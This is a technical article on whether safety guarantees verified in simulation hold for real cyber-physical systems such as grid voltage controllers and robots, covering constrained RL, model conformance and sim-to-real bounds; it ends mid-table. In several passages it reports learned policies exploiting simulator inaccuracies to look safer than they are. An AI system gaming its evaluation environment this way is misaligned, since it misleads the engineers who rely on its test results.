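# Do safety properties verified in simulation hold in deployed cyber-physical systems?

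## What it means to verify safety in simulation

A cyber-physical system combines software with the physical equipment it senses and controls, such as a grid controller with its lines and transformers, an autopilot with its aircraft, or a motion controller with its robot. Engineers usually develop the software against a simulation, where mistakes damage no equipment and a computer can simulate years of operation quickly. Before connecting the software to real equipment, they must judge which safety properties that held in simulation will still hold. A safety property is a statement of what must not happen, such as "voltage never exceeds its limit", together with the conditions under which it should hold.

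A distribution network is the part of the grid between a substation and its customers. Voltage falls along the line as load rises, and local solar generation can push it up. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, train a neural network controller to correct the voltage by switching capacitor banks and charging or discharging a battery, with the usual aim of keeping it within 5% of its nominal value. The controller learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), entirely in OpenDSS, a program that computes voltages and power flows. If a controller of this type ran for a million simulated hours without breaking a limit, what could a utility conclude about its own substation?

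If a simulated substation runs for a million hours (114 years) without a violation, and the hours are independent draws from one fixed mix of conditions, the run supports a violation rate below about three per million hours, or one in 38 years, at 95% confidence. A utility with 1,000 such substations could still see 26 violations a year. Reliability engineers call this zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have calibrated the system to pass. This is always true of a learned controller, because training adjusts it until it does well in the simulator. The bound remains valid for fresh simulated hours, but it applies to a simulated substation, and training has fitted the controller to this particular simulator, including its errors.

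### From software to the field

In engineering, the plant is the physical equipment or process being controlled, here the lines, transformers and customers' loads. The controller reads measurements and issues commands. A learned controller is also called a policy. A simulator is a program that computes how the plant would respond to those commands.

Co-simulation runs several simulators together, each modelling one part of the system, and passes values between them at set times. A grid study could couple a power-flow program to a model of the communication network. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (Steinbrink, Lehnhoff and colleagues, 2017) identifies reuse as the main benefit, since specialists can build and validate each model separately. A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. In a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test,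 real equipment exchanges signals with a simulation that runs in real time, so one simulated second takes one actual second.

*Advanced Testing Chain Supporting the Validation of Smart Grid Systems and Technologies* (Brandl, Kotsampopoulos and colleagues, 2018) arranges these environments into four laboratory stages followed by a field test. *Achievements, Experiences, and Lessons Learned from the European Research Infrastructure ERIGrid* (Strasser, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same chain as the working method of a European network of grid laboratories.

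| Stage | What becomes real | What stays idealised |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Nothing: algorithm and plant model share one program | Plant, controller hardware and the link between them |
| Software-in-the-loop or co-simulation | The exchange of data between separate programs | Plant and controller hardware |
| Controller HIL | The control device, with its processor, ports, noise and delays | All power equipment |
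| Combined controller and power HIL | Some power equipment, such as an inverter | The rest of the grid |
| Field test | The whole plant | Nothing, though the trial meets only the conditions of its own weeks |

In one example from Brandl and colleagues, a controller switches on banks of electrical load so that a diesel generator never runs below 30% of its rating. Simulated load banks follow commands perfectly, but physical ones can be set only to certain power levels and respond late. The test includes these limits only at the last laboratory stage.

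A digital twin can supply the plant model at any stage before the field, so it has no fixed place in the table. A later stage does not make an earlier one redundant. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that a repeatable simulation cannot establish how fast a hardware relay responds, and that a field trial cannot recover a software timing fault that nobody logged.

### Three kinds of safety property

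For the physical network, Akter and Nazaripouya write the voltage requirement in the obvious way: every node stays between a minimum and a maximum. Their training problem uses a weaker statement. It is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of sequential decisions in which a policy maximises reward while keeping **expected cost under a budget**:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

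Here $c_t$ is the cost of any violation at step $t$, $d$ is the budget, and the expectation averages over all possible runs. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same violation at the start.

A **bound on the probability of violation** concerns whole runs. If $C$ is the set of safe states and $s_t$ the state at step $t$, it reads:

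$$\Pr\left(s_t\in C \text{ for every } t\le T\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

The strictest property is **a set of states the system never leaves**:

$$x(0)\in C \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in C \text{ for all } t\ge 0$$

Control theorists call this forward invariance. The set $C$ usually has to be smaller than the set of states that are safe at this instant. For example, a car 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second hasn't crashed yet. But if its brakes can decelerate it at no more than 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. No controller can stop it in time, so its state belongs outside $C$.

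A controller can satisfy one of these properties and violate another. Suppose the average time that voltage is outside its limits, undiscounted, must not exceed one minute per day. Controller A lets voltage leave its limits for one minute every day. Controller B keeps voltage within its limits on 999 days in 1,000 but lets it stay outside them for 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, on the remaining day. Both average one minute a day, so both meet the requirement. If the requirement is instead that 99% of days pass without any violation, B meets it and A doesn't, because only the number of bad days matters, not their severity. Neither controller satisfies invariance, because both let voltage leave its limits.

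Optimisation can produce B-like behaviour by itself. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent at each step either stops or takes one unit of reward along with one unit of damage. If average damage may not exceed 5 units, an optimal policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is exactly 5 units, but one run in six does no damage and about one in 38 does 20 units or more.

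The probability of at least one violation in a run cannot exceed the expected number of violations (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). An undiscounted budget of 0.01 violating steps per run therefore guarantees that at most 1% of runs contain a violation. A budget of one or more does not limit that percentage. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that constraining a suitable cost can guarantee the probability bound, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

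The phrase "safe with high probability" needs care for the same reason. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means that, with high probability over the randomness of learning and of the sampled models, every policy the method selects meets its limit on *expected* cost. The cost of an individual run may still exceed that limit.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists grid voltage limits among the hard constraints, where a single violation is catastrophic, and places the Lagrangian methods that Akter and Nazaripouya build on at the soft end of its scale. Utility practice tolerates some violations. In the United States, the Rural Utilities Service's *Voltage Levels on Rural Electric Distribution Systems* (2012) recommends 114 to 126 volts at the customer's connection on a 120-volt base, measures voltage as a ten-minute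 average, and quotes a national standard under which excursions should be "infrequent". Outside a wider band of 110 to 127 volts, customers' equipment may suffer serious damage. A safety claim for the substation that reflects this practice would probably limit how often voltage leaves the inner band and allow almost no excursions from the outer one. An expected-cost budget can express the first limit if every step outside the inner band has the same cost and later steps are not discounted. For the outer band, the budget would have to be close to zero, because a larger one would allow rare days like controller B's.

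### Proof, testing and validation

The million simulated hours are a test, whereas a proof can cover every possible run of a mathematical model, including those no test sampled. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) states that a system that succeeds in a million trials can fail in the next one unless someone has proved invariance.

The weak point of a proof is its assumptions. Kim criticizes theorems that assume a safe controller exists and then conclude that the system is safe. This assumption is often implicit in how a proof treats actuator limits. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) models a tap changer, the device that adjusts a transformer's output voltage, with a range of 10% either way in 32 steps, or 0.75 volts per step on a 120-volt base. A proof that lets the controller make corrections of any size therefore doesn't describe the equipment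 utilities own.

Validation checks whether the model resembles the plant, and it requires measurements from the plant. Neither a test nor a proof about the model checks this. Singh and colleagues distinguish validation from verification in the narrow sense, which checks that a program correctly solves the model it specifies. For example, OpenDSS could correctly solve its equations for a network even if someone had entered the wrong cable lengths. The test would pass and a proof about the same equations would be sound, but the real substation could still exceed its limits. The mathematical theory of model error addresses how large a mismatch can be while a guarantee still holds.

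### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and its behavior in reality. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that it is many gaps with separate causes. The robot examples below follow their survey, and the grid examples are illustrations.

- **Wrong parameters.** The model gives a cable too little resistance and predicts 116 volts at a house that receives 113.
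- **Missing physics.** Robot simulators rarely model the battery, whose voltage sags under load and cuts the torque that the motors can deliver.
- **Missing protection logic.** A motor driver caps its current to protect itself, so a command that worked in simulation produces less force.
- **Timing and delay.** A measurement arrives late, and the controller corrects a voltage dip that has already passed.
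- **Sensor error.** The simulator adds independent random noise to each reading, while the errors of a real sensor persist from one reading to the next and change with temperature.
- **Untested conditions.** No simulated day includes a storm that takes half the network out of service.
- **Change in the plant.** Customers install solar panels after the engineers have built the model, or a robot's gears wear.

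*Physical AI* (2026) adds a mismatch in scoring, where the simulator may pass something that would fail in reality. For example, a program that checks only how deep a robot has pushed a part might pass an insertion that would come loose. A simulator that checks one voltage snapshot an hour has the same defect if the standard applies to ten-minute averages.

The remedy depends on the cause. For errors in the modelled physics, *Physical AI* recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware and comparing the responses. Better measurement can then correct a wrong parameter. Where a parameter stays uncertain, developers often use domain randomisation, which trains the controller across many simulators with randomly varied physical parameters. Varying these parameters does not compensate for a protection function that all the simulators omit.

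Feedback enlarges these errors. The controller acts on a slightly wrong reading, its action affects the plant, and the next decision starts from a state that the simulation would not have reached. Training can make the problem worse, because a learned policy may score well by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn. Its good results then come disproportionately from situations that the simulator models incorrectly.

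### Fidelity for a purpose

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the behaviour that matters for a stated use. Every simulator differs from the system it models, so its fidelity can only be judged for a particular use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) aims to show that a digital twin of UK airspace is good enough "for its intended uses", which are to train and test software agents for air traffic control. The twin covers flights above 19,500 feet and represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form, so its accuracy in predicting cruising aircraft is not evidence that it predicts arrivals accurately.

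The voltage simulator has a similar limit. A power-flow calculation finds the settled voltage at each step. It may match meter readings to a fraction of a volt in ordinary conditions without modelling the first tenth of a second after a short circuit, when protective relays operate. Much of what happens then also depends on inverter-based resources, the solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics and whose behaviour is largely determined by software. Singh and colleagues turn this into a rule that validation should cover the part of the simulation that the safety claim depends on. For example, a realistic image of a robot's grasp is not evidence about contact force.

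A controller can also transfer well from an imperfect simulator if it tolerates the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore distinguish the mismatch between simulator and reality from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's expected reward between the two. For safety, we have to compare violations rather than expected reward, because averages can match even when the worst days differ, as controllers A and B illustrate.

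A safety claim based on simulation must also include the conditions under which it applies. A simulator's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with measurements. Keane and colleagues plan to check whether live data stay inside such a range and to warn the agents when predictions are no longer trustworthy. This is a form of runtime monitor, a check during operation that detects when the system leaves the conditions its guarantee assumed. Some monitors also hand control to a simpler controller. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, needs the same boundary. Suppose 900,000 of the million simulated hours resemble conditions that the utility has metered. Results for the other 100,000 depend on the model alone, and those hours are likely to include the heat waves and equipment failures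 for which the utility wanted a simulator.

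## Theory: when a guarantee about a model holds for the real system

A proof about a model also holds for the real system if the model allows everything the real system does. Suppose someone proves that voltage on a street stays within limits as long as each house draws between 0 and 10 kilowatts. The proof holds for any pattern of cooking, heating and car charging within that range. If one house draws 14 kilowatts, the voltage may still stay within limits, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

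### The system and its model

Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a Caltech thesis, makes this condition precise by separating two things that control theory often treats as one. The system consists of the values that perfect, continuous measurements of the plant would give. The model describes how those values can change. For each state $x$ and input $u$ it contains a set $F(x,u)$ of possible rates of change, which allows for whatever the engineers do not know. The model is valid over a range of states and inputs if the real rate of change always lies in that set:

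$$\frac{d\bar x}{dt}\in F(\bar x,\bar u)$$

The bars mark values of the real system. To use such a model, engineers choose a region $S$ of safe states where, at every point on the edge, some input stops all the motions in $F$ from crossing outwards. A system that starts in $S$ never leaves it if the model is valid and the controller always applies such an input, because the real motion is then one of the motions in $F$, and none of those crosses the edge outwards.

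The set $F$ usually comes from ranges of physical parameters. In Gurriet's example, an airliner's mass falls as it burns fuel, its drag coefficient is fixed but uncertain, and the winds it meets are both variable and uncertain. Wider ranges make the model more likely to be valid, but they also require a more cautious controller, and if they are wide enough, no controller can keep the system in the region. A model that predicts a single rate of change is valid only if every parameter is exactly right, which nobody can verify.

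The reasoning has to cover the controller's hardware too. A digital controller works from an estimate of the state, and the state keeps changing until the next command takes effect. Gurriet therefore requires each command to be safe for every state the system could occupy in the meantime. For example, suppose a voltage sensor is accurate to 0.5 volts, the controller reads it every 4 seconds and takes 1 second to act, and voltage can drift by 0.2 volts per second. By the time a new command replaces the old one, the true voltage may differ from the reading by 1.5 volts. After a reading of 115 volts, the voltage could therefore fall below a limit of 114. *Realizable Set Invariance Conditions for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) applies this requirement to a numerical example of a ground robot with noisy perception.

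Evidence that a model is valid applies only within its validation domain. As Gurriet writes, "we cannot prove anything about reality". If the theorem's other conditions hold, an engineer who is, for example, 95% confident that the model is valid can be at least 95% confident that the system is safe.

### Making the model wide enough

The usual check on such a model is to compute every output it could produce at each time step and confirm that none is unsafe (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). The result also holds for the real system if those sets contain every output the real system can produce. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this containment as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. To see why it is necessary, suppose the real system could produce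 an output of 113 volts that the model excludes. The statement "voltage never equals 113" would then be true of the model but false of the system.

Some properties need more than this. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares three relations between a model and a system, from weakest to strictest.

| Relation | What the model must be able to reproduce | What carries over |
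|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every real output, taken one time step at a time | Limits on the output at each step |
| Trace conformance | Every complete sequence of real outputs | Also rules about the order and duration of events |
| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of real outputs and internal states together | Also properties of the internal states |

Their example is a pendulum at rest. In the model, an unknown push moves it to $a$ or $-a$ at the first step, and the second reading is the same as the first. A real pendulum that swung from $a$ to $-a$ would still satisfy reachset conformance, because the model allows each reading at its step, even though it never produces that sequence. A limit on the size of the reading, proved for the model, would therefore hold for the real pendulum, but a proof that the two readings always match would not. On a power grid, a limit on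 each voltage reading needs only reachset conformance, the weakest relation, while a rule that no dip lasts more than ten minutes generally needs trace conformance.

Lützow and colleagues start from an existing model and widen its uncertainty ranges until it can reproduce all the recorded data. They use optimisation to choose the ranges that keep the reachable sets as small as possible, since needlessly large sets would overlap with unsafe outputs and make the proof fail. The fitted model is guaranteed to contain the recorded trajectories, but not new ones. The method does bound the probability that the model contains a new trajectory drawn from the distribution that produced the data. Data from a year of ordinary weather therefore gives no such bound for a storm.

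### How far an average cost can move

Containment requires the model to include every behaviour of the real system, so a single excluded behaviour breaks it. A constrained Markov decision process, by contrast, limits only expected cost, which a small mismatch between simulator and plant may change only slightly. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) uses this to bound the real cost of a policy that has run only in simulation.

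Let $C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{sim}}$ be the policy's expected discounted total cost on the plant and in the simulator, starting from the same initial conditions. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted future cost on the real plant from state $s$. Moving the state by a distance $x$ changes $V$ by at most $Lx$, where $L$ is a constant.

The derivation compares a series of imaginary runs. In run $k$, the simulator determines the first $k$ transitions and the real plant determines all later ones. Let $H_k$ be the expected cost of that run. Then $H_0$ is the real cost, and as $k$ grows $H_k$ approaches the simulated cost, because discounting makes the remaining real steps negligible. Runs $k$ and $k+1$ are identical until the policy takes action $a_k$ in state $s_k$. After that action, the next state comes from the plant in one run and from the simulator in the other, and both runs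 then continue on the plant. Their costs differ by

$$H_k-H_{k+1}=\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Let $D(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions of $s'$. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the simulator's predicted states to obtain the real distribution. If both predictions are single points, it is simply the distance between them. By the definition of $L$, the difference between the two expectations is at most $L\,D(s_k,a_k)$.

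Adding up the differences for all $k$ leads from the real cost to the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}\le C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average of $D(s,a)$ over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulator, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ on step $k$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because these weights are scaled to add up to 1.

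Suppose that the budget is 10, the simulated cost is 6, $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=2$. The factor multiplying $\bar D$ is then 18. With an average mismatch of 0.1, the real cost is at most 7.8, so the policy is within budget on the real plant. With a mismatch of 0.3, the bound is 11.4, which no longer guarantees that the policy is within budget, although its real cost may still be below 10. The largest mismatch for which the guarantee holds is about 0.22. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same $L$, the factor would be 198 and the largest acceptable mismatch about 0.02, because small errors have longer to accumulate.

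The constant $L$ is harder to obtain than this example suggests, because $V$ describes the real plant. A similar bound holds if the imaginary runs start on the plant and then switch to the simulator. Engineers could then estimate $L$ in the simulator, but they would have to run the policy on the plant first, because the mismatch is averaged over the states the policy visits there.

A finite $L$ may also not exist. If a step costs 1 whenever voltage is below 114 volts and 0 otherwise, the cost jumps at the limit, and future cost generally jumps too, however close together two states are. The cost that As and colleagues use for a robot dog has the same kind of jump, because it is 1 whenever a joint enters the outer part of its range. Letting the cost rise gradually from 0 at 115 volts to 1 at 114, and stay at 1 below that, removes the jump. This cost is never smaller than the original, so a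 budget on it also limits the violations.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

To use the bound during training, we can add a penalty for mismatch to the cost at every step. A penalty of $\gamma L\,D(s,a)$ is enough, because its discounted total equals the second term of the bound. The formula printed in *SPiDR* sets the penalty at $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the mismatch, which is ten times as much when $\gamma=0.9$, because it treats the discounted total of the costs as if it were their weighted average per step. In the example with a mismatch of 0.1 everywhere, the sufficient penalty is 0.18 per step and adds 1.8 to the total. The printed penalty is 1.8 per step and adds 18, so the penalised cost is 24 and training would reject a policy that the bound certifies. This error makes the method more cautious but doesn't invalidate its guarantee.

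That guarantee follows directly from the bound. As and colleagues consider a family of simulators with different physical parameters and take the worst mismatch in the family at each state and action. If the penalty covers this mismatch and the policy's penalised cost in simulation stays within the budget, its cost on the real plant does too. The theorem assumes that at least one policy can meet the penalised budget.

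Nobody can compute the mismatch without data from the plant, so the algorithm replaces it with something that simulation does provide. It modifies domain randomisation as follows:

1. It draws the simulators at random and runs the current policy in each of them.
2. At every step, it starts several more simulators from the same state with the same action and records the next state in each.
3. It computes the variance of each component of the next state across those simulators and adds the variances up. Call the result $v(s,a)$.
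4. It replaces the cost $c$ with $c+\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution, and passes the data to any standard algorithm for constrained problems.

In simulated tests on three walking and running tasks, eight extra simulators per step were enough to keep the cost within budget, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32. The penalty is largest where small differences in parameters have large effects, such as near the upright position for a pole balancing on a cart. Lowering the budget instead would require the same extra caution everywhere, including in states that the simulator predicts well. Policies trained this way also met their budgets on a physical race car and a robot dog, while those trained with ordinary domain randomisation did not.

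### Errors that all the simulators share

Disagreement between simulators measures only the effect of the parameters that someone chose to vary. For example, several grid simulators might use different cable resistances and loads but all omit the protection that disconnects a solar inverter when voltage dips. After a dip, they could all predict a recovery to between 117.9 and 118.1 volts, while on the real feeder the inverter disconnects and voltage settles at 112. The predictions would differ by at most 0.2 volts, but each would be wrong by about 6 volts.

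A larger $\lambda$ does not solve this problem in practice. A value large enough to cover the 6-volt error here would be excessive wherever the simulators disagree for ordinary reasons. In a state where their predictions span 2 volts, the variance is a hundred times larger, so the penalty would correspond to a 600-volt mismatch. The policy would avoid such states completely, or training would find no acceptable policy.

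As and colleagues do prove a link between disagreement and mismatch, but it needs an assumption about the real plant. With high probability, the worst mismatch in the family at a given state and action satisfies

$$D_{\max}\le A\,v+B\,\varepsilon+R_n$$

where $n$ is the number of extra simulators, $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $v$, and the remainder $R_n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The number $\varepsilon$ does not shrink, because it limits how far the real dynamics may lie from the average of the simulators, and no amount of simulation can measure it. The proof also assumes that the predicted next states always have some minimum spread. This ensures that a sufficiently large $\lambda$ exists, but how large it must be depends on $\varepsilon$.

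The assumption fails for the missing inverter protection. The paper measures the distance behind $\varepsilon$ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real plant can reach states that have zero probability in the simulators. For example, no finite $\varepsilon$ exists if every simulator predicts about 118 volts and the feeder drops to 112.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that even a slight bias shared by all the simulators can matter. A policy chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to either a rewarding but costly state or a free one. The system then stays in that state. In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. On the real system, both probabilities are 0.1 higher. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 5.4, training always chooses the first action, which earns more reward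 and costs exactly 5.4 in simulation but 6.3 on the real system. Because the simulators are identical, comparing their probabilities cannot reveal the bias. The variance $v$ would not reveal it either. It would be nonzero, since it also counts ordinary randomness in the next state, but nearly the same for both actions.

There is some evidence that the penalty helps even when the simulators omit part of the real system's behaviour. In one simulated test, all the training simulators used a simple car model without tyre forces, and the evaluation used a fuller model that included them. SPiDR was the only method compared that stayed within budget. Ordinary domain randomisation remained unsafe even when the range of one parameter, the throttle setting, was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The penalty may have helped by discouraging fast driving, where the parameters matter most and tyre forces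 also matter. But an omission can also affect states in which every simulator predicts the same normal behaviour, as the inverter protection does. The penalty does not discourage entering those states, because the simulators' predictions do not differ there.

Choosing $\lambda$ raises a similar difficulty. The paper recommends starting with a large value on the real system and reducing it until the measured cost approaches the budget. This is sensible, but it means that hardware measurements justify the final value. Safety on the first run depends on whether the initial guess was large enough.

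Robust CMDP methods approach the problem more directly, by requiring the policy to meet its budget in every model of a chosen set:

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P} C_p(\pi)\le d$$

Suppose a policy has costs of 4, 6 and 14 in three simulators and the budget is 10. Ordinary domain randomisation accepts the policy because the average cost is 8, while a robust method rejects it because the highest is 14. If a robust method accepts a policy and the real plant belongs to $\mathcal P$, the plant's cost is within budget, with no need for $L$ or a penalty. Robust training is hard to compute because it has to find the worst model for each policy, and the model with the highest cost may differ from the one with the lowest reward. Methods by Zhang and colleagues and by Kitamura and colleagues, both from 2024, have proofs for this problem, according to As and colleagues, who describe such methods as hard to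 scale. The guarantee also covers only plants in $\mathcal P$, so if no model in the set has inverter protection, it does not cover a plant that does.

### Training selects for simulator errors

A simulator can be accurate on average across a large group of policies and still be badly wrong about the one that training selects. Suppose that 1,000 candidate policies all have a true risk score of 10, where lower is safer, and that the simulator's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The lowest estimate will be about 6.8. If the safety limit is 8, about 23 policies will appear to meet it, although none does.

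Running the winner for longer in the same simulator does not correct this error, because it comes from the simulator's physics. A million more simulated hours will still give about 6.8. A second simulator with independent errors would give about 10 on average, because nobody used it to choose the policy. If both simulators lack the same protection function, their errors are not independent and the second check is much less useful.

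The effect grows with the number of candidates. The winner's apparent cost is 8.5 with 10 candidates and 5.1 with a million. Similar policies tend to share the same errors, so a training run that tries a million policies has far fewer than a million independent chances to find a favourable error. Real differences between policies also reduce the effect. If true costs vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors, the best of 1,000 policies has an apparent cost of about 5.4 and a true cost of about 7.7 on average, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

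Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, and it can steer towards errors as well as find them by chance. As and colleagues note that a policy may learn to spend much of its time in states whose cost the simulator underestimates. This changes $\bar D$ in the bound, because $\bar D$ is an average over the states the new policy visits. Suppose a utility compares its simulator with records from the existing controller, which keeps the battery about half full, and finds a mismatch of 0.1. A learned controller that often drains the battery may work mostly in a region where the mismatch is 0.3. The certificate in the earlier example then rises from 7.8 to 11.4, even though the simulator is the same and the comparison with the records was correct.

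This selection does not affect results that hold for every policy at once. If a valid model contains all the real plant's possible motions, it contains them whichever controller the search picks, as long as the controller stays within the model's range of states and inputs. The drawback is that the controller is more cautious.

### From a simple model to a fuller one

Engineers often prove safety for a simplified model because the full one is too complicated. For example, they may model a drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction, although a real drone has to tilt before it can move sideways. Two results from 2026 give conditions under which the proof carries over to the fuller model. They only relate one model to another, so the fuller model still has to be valid for the actual machine.

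Bousias and Pappas (2026), in *Towards X-embodiment safety*, transfer control barrier functions. A barrier function $b(x)$ is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car approaching a wall, it could be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. The controller must keep $b$ from falling faster than a rate that depends on $b$ and vanishes at the edge:

$$\dot b(x)\ge-\alpha_b(b(x))$$

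The system can then approach the edge but never cross it. Given a barrier function $b_1$ for the simple model, the method builds one for the full model by subtracting a margin:

$$b_2(x_2)=b_1(\Pi(x_2))-\phi(V)$$

Here $\Pi(x_2)$ is the simple state that best matches the full state $x_2$, $V$ measures the gap that remains between them, and $\phi$ converts that gap into a safety margin. The two models need a coupling that makes the gap shrink at a known rate. The margin then has to satisfy

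$$\phi'(V)\,\alpha_V(V)\ge\alpha_b(\phi(V))+r(V)$$

where $\alpha_V$ is the rate at which the gap shrinks and $r$ limits the effect of the remaining difference in dynamics.

When all these functions are proportional to their arguments, with constants $c_V$, $c_b$ and $c_r$, a margin of $kV$ works if $k\ge c_r/(c_V-c_b)$. This requires $c_V>c_b$, so the gap must close faster than the barrier allows the system to approach the edge. With $c_V=5$, $c_b=1$ and $c_r=2$, the margin is half the gap. If the gap closes more slowly, at $c_V=1.5$, the margin must be four times the gap, and much of the safe region may be unusable.

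The assumption about $r$ is demanding because it requires the difference in dynamics to have no effect whenever the gap is zero. A steady crosswind that appears only in the full model would generally violate this, because it pushes the drone off course even when the two states match.

The proof also wrongly assumes that every input satisfies the inequality at each state, whereas a barrier function guarantees only that at least one does. The practical method does not depend on this assumption. At each moment, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the input closest to the ordinary controller's output that satisfies the barrier condition for the full model. Any solution it finds is safe for that model, but whether one always exists within the motors' limits remains open. Kim criticises other safety proofs for assuming that it does.

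Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound a probability instead. In a cascade system, inner variables affect outer ones but not the reverse. A drone's tilt determines how its position changes, for example, while its position does not affect its tilt. The policy trains on a model in which the drone takes any commanded tilt instantly. On the full model, a separate low-level controller tracks the command with some error. If the policy's expected number of violating steps in training is at most $\delta$, the full system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

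$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

In this formula, $L$ measures how strongly an error in tilt changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity. $\alpha$ is the fraction of tracking error that persists from one step to the next, $e_0$ is the initial error, and $\beta$ is the error added per unit of change in the command. $D$ is an upper bound on the expected total change in commands over the run. The proof bounds the difference between the two models at each step and adds up these bounds. The probability of any event, including "safe throughout", differs between the models by at most this sum.

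With $\delta=0.01$, $L=0.05$, $\alpha=0.5$, $e_0=0$, $\beta=0.5$ and $D=0.4$, the guarantee is 97%. A sluggish low-level controller with $\alpha=0.95$ reduces it to 79%. With $\alpha$ back at 0.5, a run ten times as long also reduces it to 79% if the commands keep changing at the same pace, because $D$ rises to 4. In continuous operation, the guarantee eventually falls to zero unless the commands settle down.

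The result needs six assumptions. The system must have the cascade structure. The two models must predict the same outer motion whenever the actual tilt equals the commanded tilt, and they must start from the same distribution of outer states. The tracking error must shrink as described, and the total change in commands must be bounded. Finally, $L$ must be finite, which requires some randomness in the motion. If the motion were deterministic, two slightly different tilts would lead to two different next states, and this measure of difference would take its maximum value however close those states were.

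Rabiei and colleagues test the idea on a simulated drone that must reach a target without crossing a boundary. They vary the low-level controller and run each version from 100 starting conditions. Violations occur only when this controller is both slow and poorly damped, which is also when the tracking error is largest. This supports the qualitative prediction that better tracking preserves safety, but it does not test the formula. The drone's equations contain no noise, so $L$ has no finite value. Training also limited the average violation per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem limits the expected total over the run. Over 400 steps, the training limit would permit at least ten violating steps on average, compared with 0.025 under the theorem.

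## Simulation-only studies of learned grid control

Most published tests of learned grid controllers take place entirely in simulators. Many concern transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry power from power stations to towns. Operators must keep the current in every line within its safe limit. A controller can relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's topology to reroute power. To do this, it switches a line in or out, or moves a line, load or generator from one busbar (a shared connection point in a substation) to another. It can also redispatch generators, raising the output of some and lowering that of others, or curtail wind and solar plants. Other controllers adjust the voltages that generators maintain.

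Redispatching is expensive because the grid operator has to compensate the plants' owners, whereas changing the topology only requires operating switches. But good topologies are hard to find. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) note in *RL2Grid* that a single substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations and no existing method finds the best topology for a large grid.

### How Grid2Op simulates a grid

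RTE, the French transmission operator, develops Grid2Op, an open-source program for testing such controllers. RTE also launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and these use Grid2Op. One step usually represents five minutes. The Grid2Op documentation gives the order of calculation:

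1. The program takes the controller's action and reads the next values of demand and planned generation from a prepared time series.
2. It works out what each generator can produce, given how fast its output can change. If no feasible combination exists, the episode ends.
3. A power-flow solver computes the settled voltages and flows. If it finds no solution, the episode ends.
4. The program disconnects any line whose flow is far above its limit, or has been above it for too many steps. It then returns to the solver, because the power now takes other paths.
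5. Once no more lines disconnect, the controller receives the new state.

An episode also ends if a load or generator is disconnected or the grid splits into separate parts. A cascade, in which overloaded lines disconnect one after another, happens within a single step, so the controller cannot intervene partway through.

### Survival and overloads in RL2Grid

RL2Grid is a set of standard tasks built on Grid2Op. Its episodes last a month, or about 8,000 steps, and its main score is survival, the average fraction of the month that passes before the grid collapses. The table shows the scores for topology control with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity and uses the learned policy only when a line reaches that level. The restore rule also moves the grid back towards its original topology while the lines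 are below this threshold.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with restore rule |
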